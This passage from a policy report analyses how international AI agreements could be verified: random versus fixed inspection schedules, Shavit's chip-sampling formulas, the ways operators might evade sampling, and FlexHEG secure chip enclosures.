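The formula favors the operator in two ways. It assumes the operator has enough chips to keep supplying the training run, which means 76,000 in the faster case. An operator with only 50,000 would need 83 days. The formula also assumes that a training run can absorb new chips every day without losing efficiency. An operator that had to alter all its chips before starting would do best with about 54,000 and would need 108 days.

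### Fixed and random visits

Suppose that inspectors visit every 90 days and always detect tampering if any chip in the building has been altered. (Shavit's proposal addresses how many chips they must examine to come close to that.) If the visit dates are fixed, an operator can start tampering the day after a visit. At 1,000 chips a day, it finishes on day 76, two weeks before the next visit, so the inspectors have no chance of interrupting the work.

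Suppose visits still average one every 90 days, but each day carries the same small chance of a visit, no matter how recent the last one was. The chance that no visit comes within *T* days is then *e*^(−*T*/90), where *e* is about 2.718. For a 76-day window, this is 43 percent, so the inspectors have a 57 percent chance of arriving during the run without making more visits on average.

| How the operator alters chips | Compute breakout window | Visits during the window, fixed every 90 days | Chance of no visit, random dates averaging 90 days |
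|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at once | 58 days | 0 | 53% |
| 1,000 a day | 76 days | 0 | 43% |
| 100 a day | 241 days | 2 | 7% |

Fixed visits are sometimes better than random ones. In the last row, fixed visits are certain to catch an operator who needs 241 days, while random ones leave a 7 percent chance of escape. A fixed schedule always catches tampering that takes longer than the interval between visits, but an operator who can choose when to start can always escape detection if the work takes less time than that. An inspector who does not know how fast the operator can alter chips cannot tell whether a fixed schedule will work. The inspector could keep a few fixed visits as a backstop and add random ones, as the IAEA does.

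Making one visit on a random date in each quarter has the same weakness as the quotas in Dresher's game. If the inspectors come on the tenth day of a 90-day quarter, they cannot return until the next quarter begins, and the operator has 80 safe days. A visit early enough to leave 76 safe days would happen in about one quarter in six, so a patient operator could wait for one.

The IAEA's three common levels are 20, 50 and 90 percent. For a 76-day window, a 20 percent chance of a visit during the run requires random visits averaging one every 341 days. A 50 percent chance requires one every 110 days, and a 90 percent chance requires one every 33 days, or 11 a year. Eleven visits a year would be a heavy schedule but not an unheard-of one. With ten inspectors staying three days each time, they would take 330 person-days. The IAEA's standard agreement sets a yearly ceiling of at least 450 person-days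 for a facility with more than a small amount of plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent.

These figures count a visit on the last day of the run as a success, but inspectors need time to confirm their findings and governments need time to respond. If that takes 14 days, only a visit in the first 62 days can stop the run, and the operator's chance of finishing rises from 43 to 50 percent. An inspector that misses half of all tampering would have to visit twice as often to compensate, assuming each visit has an independent chance of detecting it.

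### A shrinking window

Critics of the significant quantity think the IAEA set it too high, but at least the physics of plutonium doesn't change, whereas the amount of computation needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 releases with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models in the world. He attributed this largely to better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given capability needs about a sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before.

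If that rate continued, the worked example would change quickly. The table assumes the same chips and a constant capability for the prohibited model.

| | Operations needed | Window at 1,000 chips a day | Window on 50,000 chips altered at once | Chance of no visit at 1,000 chips a day, random dates averaging 90 days | Average interval for a 90% chance of a visit at 1,000 chips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
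| Now | 10^26 | 76 days | 58 days | 43% | 33 days |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 31 days | 10 days | 71% | 13 days |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 13 days | 1.6 days | 87% | 5.5 days |

Within two years, inspectors would have to visit more than once a week. An agreement would then need continuous oversight, such as permanent staff or remote monitoring, and visits would serve mainly to check that this oversight could be trusted. Chip designers could also keep the window from shrinking by making chips slower to alter. To keep it at 76 days after one year, they would have to cut the operator's rate from 1,000 chips a day to about 170.

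Efficiency may be rising faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But larger training runs also lower this measure, and Radar Digital notes in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that tests of the models' abilities showed no equivalent jump.

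Kaplan's disclosure also covers only most of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models may have used more computation, and considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them. At that size, an operator altering 1,000 chips a day would need 132 days, and the chance of no visit in that time would fall to 23 percent. Whether visits every 90 days are enough therefore depends on which model the agreement is meant to prevent.

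Regulators face the same choice when they set thresholds. Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported a California AI law, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With the lower threshold as the significant quantity, the window at 1,000 chips a day is 24 days, and random visits averaging 90 days apart would miss it 77 percent of the time. An agreement could instead tie its inspection interval to a threshold that experts revise every few months, though the parties could dispute each revision.

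How long a violation takes also depends on its starting point. In the IAEA's table, plutonium metal is days from a weapon and low-enriched uranium is months away. Similarly, a prohibited training run may start from a lawful model that has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and may need only the later stages that teach it to solve problems. According to Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so later training can add a good deal. An inspector who assumes that every violation starts from scratch will overestimate the time available to detect one.

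### When the finding comes after the run

Nuclear inspectors hope to find missing plutonium while a state is still turning it into a bomb. If they do, the state can return the plutonium, and other countries can measure how much comes back. Each further bomb would require another significant quantity of plutonium. A trained model, however, is a file that the operator can copy in secret before any inspector arrives, so handing over the original would not show whether copies remain.

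In the example with 1,000 chips a day, inspectors have a 57 percent chance of interrupting the run, but a visit after it ends can still prove that the operator cheated. If an altered chip shows signs of tampering for a year, inspectors who visit at random, every 90 days on average, have a 98 percent chance of arriving in time to find them.

The gap between those two figures determines how heavy the penalty must be to deter cheating. Suppose the finished model is worth 100 to the operator. The operator keeps the model if the run finishes before the cheating is exposed, so the penalty has to exceed 44. If exposure at any time within the year took the model away, a penalty of 2 would be enough, because the operator would almost never keep it. With fixed visits every 90 days, the run always finishes and exposure always follows, so the penalty has to exceed 100. There may be no penalty large enough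 to deter a state that expects the model to be decisive.

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an operator caught on day 60 of a 76-day run may still have a copy that has received 62 percent of the planned computation, and could finish training it later on other chips. Inspectors who visited on day 38, halfway through the run, would find only a quarter of the computation done, because few chips had been altered in the early weeks. Early inspections are therefore worth more than their chance of interrupting the run suggests.

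Inspections can still help after a model is finished. One copy may run on modest hardware, but running a large model for millions of users, or as thousands of automated researchers, takes many accelerators. If those chips are under inspection, heavy use of the model is a second violation, which gives inspectors another chance to detect wrongdoing. This helps much less against a model that can do its damage with only a few copies.

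The 98 percent chance of exposure also depends on the altered chips still being there when inspectors arrive. An operator who finished the run on day 76 could destroy the chips and report that they had broken down. If the inspectors accepted that explanation, no evidence would remain after the run, and the chance of exposure would fall back to 57 percent. The IAEA is stricter about nuclear material, and ends safeguards on waste only once the material is practicably irrecoverable. A similar rule for chips would require operators to keep every failed accelerator until an inspector has examined it.

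## A 2023 proposal to catch tampering by sampling chips

An inspector cannot examine every chip in a data center with 50,000 accelerators. Shavit calculated how many the inspector would need to examine to enforce rules on large training runs. A sample can be enough because a large run uses many chips, and the inspector needs to find only one of them.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose an operator has altered *m* of its *C* chips. An inspector picks *n* chips at random and always recognizes an altered one. The chance that at least one pick finds an altered chip is about

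1 − (1 − *m*/*C*)^*n*

If the operator has altered 1 percent of its chips, 299 picks give a 95 percent chance of finding one. This is true whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or 10 million, just as an opinion poll needs no larger a sample in a large country than in a small one. (In very small clusters the formula slightly overstates the work. With 10 altered chips among 1,000, 258 picks are enough.)

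The number of picks needed depends far more on the share of altered chips. If 0.1 percent are altered, the inspector needs about 3,000 picks. An imperfect examination has the same effect as a smaller share, so if the inspector recognizes only half of the altered chips it examines, the 299 picks needed at a 1 percent share become 598.

That last figure assumes that each miss is independent of the others. This is wrong if the operator used one method on every chip and the examination cannot detect it. If there is a 50 percent chance of this, examining more chips cannot raise the detection probability above 50 percent, and the inspector would do better to improve the examination than to enlarge the sample.

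CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the same formula to export controls. To be 90 percent confident that smugglers had not taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips, US officials would have to check 229 of them. Doing this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one check for every 2,000 chips.

### Logs, records and examinations

Shavit's inspectors look for more than tampering. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware interrupts the chip's work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The copy goes to the operator's storage, and a short fingerprint of it stays on the chip, where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

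An inspector can't learn anything about a training run from a fingerprint alone, so the operator also has to keep a transcript of every run, containing the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the model. For each fingerprint, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so a cluster that both sides trust repeats only a few short segments and checks that starting from one saved copy produces approximately the next. The inspector never sees the model or the data. Simpler records would be easier to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that an operator could probably falsify a registry that listed only the type and size of each job.

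The transcript check is the least finished part of the proposal. Researchers have built false transcripts that passed earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem. The inspector has one advantage, though, because the operator must commit to a transcript before knowing what tests the inspector will run.

In principle, the chips could report their fingerprints remotely, using attestation to prove that their firmware is genuine. Shavit thinks this might deter most operators. Remote reporting would not stop a state that can open its chips and forge their reports, so inspectors also examine a sample in person. They check that each chip's serial number matches the one they requested, read its log and look for physical tampering.

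For every chip in a secret run, the operator must therefore either leave the chip alone, so that its log is evidence of the run, or alter it, which usually leaves a mark. Inspection alone could miss an operator who used old firmware that keeps no log and installed the approved version shortly before the inspector arrived, because the chip would show no damage. To prevent this, Shavit suggests requiring chips to attest at an earlier date that they have the approved firmware. An attack that used a firmware flaw to forge the attestation and left no mark would still defeat both checks.

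### How many chips to sample

Shavit's equation gives the number of chips, *s*, that the inspector must sample in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × (*Tₘ* / *T*)

where *q* = [*H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × [1 − *e*^(−*f* × *Tₘ*)]

The first bracket is the earlier formula rearranged to give the number of picks. The terms are as follows.

- *p* is the detection probability the inspector wants. Shavit uses 0.9, which would deter an operator whose gain from an undetected run is less than nine times its loss from exposure.
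- *q* is the chance that a single pick finds evidence of the run. It has two parts.
- *H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*) is the share of the operator's chips that took part. *H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number one chip performs in a day and *T* is the length of the run in days, so *H* / (*a* × *T*) is the smallest number of chips that could finish in time.
- 1 − *e*^(−*f* × *Tₘ*) is the chance that a participating chip has logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of *Tₘ* days, with *f* snapshots a day on average. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, this is 95 percent. With one every 100 days it would be only 26 percent, and the inspector would need almost four times as many samples.
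- *Tₘ* / *T* divides the work between periods. A year-long run lasts for about 12 monthly rounds of sampling, so each round needs only about a twelfth of the total.

An operator with 100,000 H100s would need about 4,030 of them, or 4 percent, for a year-long run training a model with a trillion parameters. Multiplying by 95 percent gives *q* = 3.8 percent, so the inspector needs about 60 samples a year, or five a month. If the operator has altered the chips to stop them logging, the inspector has to rely on recognizing the tampering. If examinations detect it half the time, the multiplier falls from 95 to 50 percent, and the inspector needs about 113 samples a year.

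Shavit's results for other runs and stocks of chips include these:

| Model (* = projected) | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Samples a year from 1,000 chips | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B* | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
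| Chinchilla-1T* | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T* | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means that the operator has too few chips for the run. (The original caption gives *T* as 30 days, but the figures match a year-long run with 30-day monitoring periods.)

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an operator avoid detection. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and inspectors sample 20 a month. If it uses 1,200 chips for one month, the inspectors have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it uses 100 chips for a year, each pick is much less likely to find one, but the inspectors make 12 times as many picks, so their chance is still 91 percent. Shavit found that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the detection probability by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for less time, in the hope that many will not log a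 snapshot, makes detection more likely.

The equation's 90 percent chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice *H*. A snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped at the limit. An inspector can compensate by halving *H*, which requires about twice as many samples.

### How many inspectors

Shavit estimated the staff needed to catch a run of just under 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, the job would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

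The result depends on the total computing power of the world's chips, because a given run needs a smaller share of a larger total. Shavit's calculation used a total equivalent to 30 million H100s. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. This implies a total of about 20 million in late 2025, a figure that is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

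The table below repeats Shavit's calculation for both stocks at three thresholds from laws and proposals, as listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

| Size of run to detect | Inspectors needed for 20 million H100-equivalents | Inspectors needed for 50 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (California's SB 53) | 15 | 38 |
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | 153 | 382 |
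| 10^24 operations (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 1,530 | 3,820 |

At 10^26 operations, a small office could do the work. At 10^25, the work would require a staff larger than the IAEA's inspectorate within about a year, and at 10^24 the staff would be more than 13 times as large.

Some of Shavit's assumptions make these numbers too high. The equation assumes that every chip works at full capacity. At 40 percent of capacity, a run would need 2.5 times as many chips and would be easier to find, so the number of inspectors needed would fall from 382 to about 150. An inspectorate that accepted a 50 percent chance of detection would need only about 30 percent as many samples.

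The assumption of 1,000 chips per inspector per year may be too high, however, because it requires each inspector to examine four or five chips per working day. CNAS expects a check to take less than ten minutes, but that covers only an identity check and a look through a high-resolution camera. If a thorough search for tampering took a day, one inspector could examine perhaps 220 chips a year, and the number of inspectors needed would rise from 382 to more than 1,700.

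Money is less of an obstacle. At CNAS's figure of $200 per inspection, 382,000 checks would cost $76 million a year, about the price of 2,500 H100s, plus fixed costs such as salaries. Thorough examinations would cost more than CNAS's quick ones.

The workload will also grow. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the threshold stays the same, the number of samples also grows 2.5-fold a year. It grows faster if the inspectorate lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. Rahman uses an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which would make the number of samples grow 7.5-fold a year. With the sixfold yearly efficiency gain assumed earlier for inspection intervals, it would grow 15-fold.

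Inspectors should also weight the draw by computing power. If an old chip and a new one have the same chance of selection, an operator can lower its risk by using only its most powerful chips, because it needs fewer of them.

### Chips missing from the register

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Shavit therefore proposes a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Each holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing in its care, at any stage from uncut wafer to finished product. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the same rule, with random audits of the directory.

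The United States does not yet have records of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the export filings held by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show cumulative shipments, not what each site holds now. Public figures cannot fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five large designers, and the high end of most of its estimates is about twice the low end.

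Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The evidence is indirect. Epoch AI reports that specific allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000, and most remain unproven in court. But if one operator held even 290,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent utilization, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in ten days. An inspectorate that sampled only registered chips could not detect that run.

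Inspectors who sample chips at random from a register can check whether the operator still has them, but they can't find chips that were never listed. If the operator cannot produce a listed chip, the inspectors have found a problem, though they then have to judge whether the chip really broke down, as operators will often say. To find unlisted chips, they have to pick chips from the racks and check whether they are registered. Financial auditors also check in both directions when they trace entries to goods in the warehouse and goods back to entries.

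Counting chips takes much less work than examining them. Aarne and Grunewald estimate in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. An auditor visiting a large data center can count the servers and look closely at only a few. This can detect missing chips, but an altered chip still in its rack would pass the count.

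The proposal has two further gaps. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the security features it needs. The chips also have other uses, such as climate modeling, and firmware cannot yet reliably distinguish these from AI training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt from logging for now. The guarantee therefore covers only the chips that an operator agrees to have monitored, and an operator planning a secret training run would use the others.

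### Substitutes and predictable samples

The calculation also assumes that inspectors test the same chips they chose. An operator that can copy a chip's identity can easily defeat sampling. In the example with 100,000 chips, inspectors ask for five a month. An operator that could give a clean chip any identity would need only five clean chips to satisfy them, even if it had altered thousands.

Labels are not enough to prevent this. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. The defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled Commerce Department auditors (Fortune, 2026). The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026).

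Avellar and Grunewald suggest first checking the chip's serial number, then switching the chip on so that it can prove its identity with its cryptographic key. A dummy would fail this test, but an unaltered chip might pass if it carried a key that the operator had extracted from an altered one. The sampling scheme therefore partly depends on the hardware security it is meant to check.

CNAS, like Avellar and Grunewald, favors asking owners to mail in the sampled chips at short notice. The later of the two proposals gives them 24 to 48 hours. Mailing saves inspectors a journey, and the deadline helps show that a chip was in the right country, but an operator still has a day or two to prepare a substitute. The operator has much less time if inspectors choose a running chip and watch a technician remove it. Shavit allows chips to be inspected on site or taken to a neutral location. Operators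 may prefer the neutral location because it keeps inspectors out of their buildings.

An operator that can predict the sample does not need substitutes at all, because it can simply leave the chosen chips alone. Some predictable patterns are easy to create by accident:

- Inspectors might skip chips that they have already examined. An operator could then alter those chips safely. Every chip has to go back into the draw.
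- To save on travel, they might take all their samples from one building. Suppose an operator has ten equal buildings and has altered 1 percent of its chips, all in one building. If inspectors pick one building at random and examine 299 chips there, their chance of finding tampering is about 10 percent, not 95. They should draw from the whole register first and then go wherever the chosen chips are.
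- They might check trusted owners less often, as CNAS suggests for well-known cloud providers. This saves work, but if the trust is misplaced, or the owner's government can overrule it, tampering will move to where inspections are rarest.

### Runs shared between operators

So far, *C* has been the number of chips one operator owns. But several operators could each contribute a small part of a prohibited run, and Shavit notes that a government might force its companies to do so.

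Suppose ten companies own 100,000 H100s each and divide the trillion-parameter run equally, so that each contributes about 403 chips. An inspector who takes the usual 60 samples a year from only one company has a 21 percent chance of finding evidence. If inspectors take 60 samples from each of the ten, the chance returns to 90 percent. The sampling rate per chip is the same as for a single operator. Sharing the run helps the companies only if some of them escape inspection.

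Shavit's solution is to treat all the world's operators as a single operator. Concentrated ownership makes this somewhat easier, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. But the rest was equivalent to about 6 million H100s in late 2025, and the trillion-parameter run needs only 4,030 of them for a year. An agreement between two countries would also have to cover chips that their companies own or rent in a third country, and that country may not let inspectors in.

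Small owners matter for the same reason. Many companies with 1,000 chips each could complete the trillion-parameter run together, but an inspector might skip them because none could complete it alone. Rahman finds that a developer could spread a run over many sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover, and ranks tracking the chips themselves among the most effective responses. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, but only while such purchases remain a small part of the market.

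### Why small violations escape

Sampling is very unlikely to catch a violation that needs only a few chips. The next table assumes a stock of 100,000 chips, none examined twice, and an inspector who always recognizes tampering.

| Altered chips | Chance that 299 samples find one | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
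| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Repeating GPT-3's training in a year would take ten H100s. Finding one of them in a worldwide stock of 10 million chips would take 2.43 million samples, almost a quarter of the stock. GPT-3 is now too old to be worth that effort, but better algorithms will let equally small groups of chips train more dangerous models.

Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because a threshold ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many samples. More sampling also cannot catch runs small enough to complete on chips outside the system, such as old, smuggled or consumer hardware, because an operator who can use those chips has no reason to risk using a registered one.

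Sampling is very unlikely to catch violations that need only one chip, such as copying its private key to forge location reports. An inspector who examined a new random sample of 299 chips out of 100,000 every month for a year would have about a 3.5 percent chance of picking the altered one. To detect tampering with a single chip, an inspectorate would need some form of monitoring on every chip.

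## Secure enclosures that record tampering or disable the chip

Random sampling will usually miss an operator who alters only a few chips, so some designers want a monitor on every chip. One of the most detailed designs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, developed the original concept. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set the demanding goal that nobody could viably bypass the chip's checks, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without ruining the chip. Meeting this goal would let governments do without chip registers and human inspections. It expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

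The proposal began as a substitute for inspections, but by April 2025 Dalrymple and his co-authors wanted to combine inspections with on-chip safeguards, at least for early versions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, concludes that nobody could justify trusting the devices without inspections until they had been widely used. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

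### A processor that checks and an enclosure that protects it

A FlexHEG has two main parts. The first is the guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, reads the data and instructions passing through, and signs statements about them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the report, favors building it into the network card that links accelerators in different servers. The processor could check the work the accelerator reports by repeating a random portion of the calculations. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would ideally have about 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power.

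The paper details how these processors could count the operations that went into a model. Each processor keeps a list of how many operations each chip has contributed, and sends the list along with any data it passes on. The receiving processor merges that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. A single running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes. At the end, the processor can sign a statement that the model used fewer than, say, 10^26 operations, without revealing anything else about it.

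An operator could cheat by exporting a partly trained model and loading it again as if it were ordinary data. One remedy is to hold unexplained data for three months before it can enter the system. Training a model with 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26 would then take about 30 months.

None of this works if the operator can reach the processor and change what it records. The second part of the design is therefore a secure enclosure around both the processor and the accelerator.

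### Past use and future promises

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough when a developer wants to show that its chips trained nothing above an agreed size last month, because an inspector who finds damage can stop trusting the record. If the developer instead promises that its chips will refuse any such run next year, it could later break that promise by openly cutting through the enclosure, bypassing the guarantee processor and starting the run. The promise is reliable only if the enclosure is tamper-responsive and disables the accelerator before anyone can reach the processor.

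*Technical Options* considers four situations, which call for different enclosures:

| Purpose | Likely attacker | Enclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company that wants to look compliant | Tamper-evident |
| Verifying a treaty | A state that wants to look compliant | Tamper-evident |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break the rules openly | Tamper-responsive, disabling the chip |
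| Protecting models and data | A thief or a rogue employee | Tamper-responsive, erasing the secrets |

A company that tampers with chips has to keep it secret, and every employee who takes part is a potential whistleblower. The company would probably tamper with only a few chips and report them lost if an inspector asked for them. Such secrets can still involve a fair number of people. For example, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make the changes that let its cars cheat on emissions tests.

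A state could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating a secure enclosure. As long as the treaty is used only for verification, the state also has to hide its tampering, because openly refusing to comply would reveal the violation without any inspection. The state may also have helped design the enclosure and planted a weakness in it. Engineers can sometimes prove that software is correct, but they have no comparable method for a physical barrier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the report, suggests that rival blocs could design the enclosures for each other's chips, or each build an enclosure and nest one inside the other.

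When chips enforce a treaty, a state that decides to leave it can openly assign thousands of experts to break into the enclosures, and a broken seal won't deter it. To protect against theft, the enclosure has to erase keys and data as soon as it detects tampering, because a thief may need only one chip and inspectors can't get a stolen model back. The enclosure doesn't have to destroy the chip, but the owner has to learn of the attack, perhaps from a missed "all OK" signal, to avoid using that chip again.

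### How the enclosures work and what they cost

The simplest tamper-evident enclosures would use the kinds of seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but it would be much harder to do so on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors, and one common type is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh, and can react within milliseconds. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures or voltages. All of these sensors need constant power, even during shipping, so the enclosure needs a battery. In the 2024 design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for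 the battery to run down. A flat battery could therefore disable a working accelerator even if nobody has tampered with it.

A physically unclonable function needs no battery. Tiny differences in manufacturing give each mesh its own electrical characteristics, and the device measures them to derive a secret key. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Also, losing the key disables the accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. An operator who obtained one unlocked copy of that firmware, perhaps from one employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

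*Technical Options* describes three ways for a chip to disable itself permanently. Capacitors can release a damaging surge of voltage, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses, which are tiny single-use switches, can permanently change the circuits, but designers must build thousands or millions of them into the chip from the start. A reactive material on the chip's surface can burn out its components, but it complicates manufacturing and may create safety hazards.

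Heat is a problem for any enclosure, because an accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts. A wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that even a 2 cm wall of solid copper would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. If the cooler is also inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the wall. Metal foam could let air through without leaving a straight path for tools, and a heat exchanger at the wall could keep the liquid inside in a closed loop.

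The need for repairs favors small enclosures. A box around a whole rack is easier to design than one fitted to each chip, but technicians will have to open it more often. If each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, a tray of four has a 19 percent chance of at least one failure, and a rack of 72 has a 98 percent chance. Designers could include spare chips and leave the failed ones in place. Otherwise, technicians will have to open the enclosure and inspectors will have to reseal it.

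Enclosures that disable the chip add a further cost because they sometimes trigger by accident. If false triggers destroy 0.1 percent of chips a year, an operator with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each loses $3 million a year. At 1 percent, it loses $30 million a year, which adds up to about 3 percent of the fleet over three years. *Technical Options* guesses that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, so a false-trigger rate of 1 percent would use up more than half of the 5 percent.

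### Can states defeat the enclosures?

The best evidence comes from cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that guard secret keys. In April 2025, only four had the highest security rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But their makers publish little about how the protection works, and the devices produce far less heat than an accelerator. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, not by opening the device.

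In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. The 2025 report says that states probably can, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

The cost of defeating each enclosure matters because a large training run needs many devices. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore treats a FlexHEG with a breakable enclosure as secure enough if, in most circumstances, most actors would lose more than they gained by breaking the rules. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and credits it with impromptu inspections that made cheating less worthwhile. But the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a huge secret weapons program.

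An enclosure that disables the chip makes tampering more expensive, even if attempts often succeed. Suppose an operator needs 50,000 altered chips. If 90 percent of its attempts succeed, it has to start with about 55,600 chips and destroys 5,600 of them, worth $167 million. If half succeed, it destroys 50,000 chips worth $1.5 billion. A covert operator also has to explain thousands of dead chips to an inspector. A purely tamper-evident enclosure doesn't cause these losses, because the chip still works after a clumsy attempt, though the attempt may leave a mark.

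Only attacks by skilled testers can show what the success rate would be. Engineers have begun to build the parts. Alongside the 2024 report, a team was working on a demonstration unit that cost less than $5,000 and was not intended to meet the full security requirements. jonathan h, recruiting on LessWrong for a company called TamperSec, wrote that its enclosures prevent even nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips, but this is the company's description of its product, not a test result. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, covered experiments in using commercially available products to destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering. Destroying a chip on command is probably easier than building the sensor, which has to detect a state's best attack without being triggered by years of heat, vibration and maintenance.

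### How long deployment would take

*Technical Options* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then stay useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started at the beginning of 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034, although *Technical Options* aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027.

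The estimate also assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, old chips will make up a large share of the total for longer. Even when their share is small, they will still work, and as algorithms improve, chips too old for the most advanced models may be able to train a model that an agreement prohibits.

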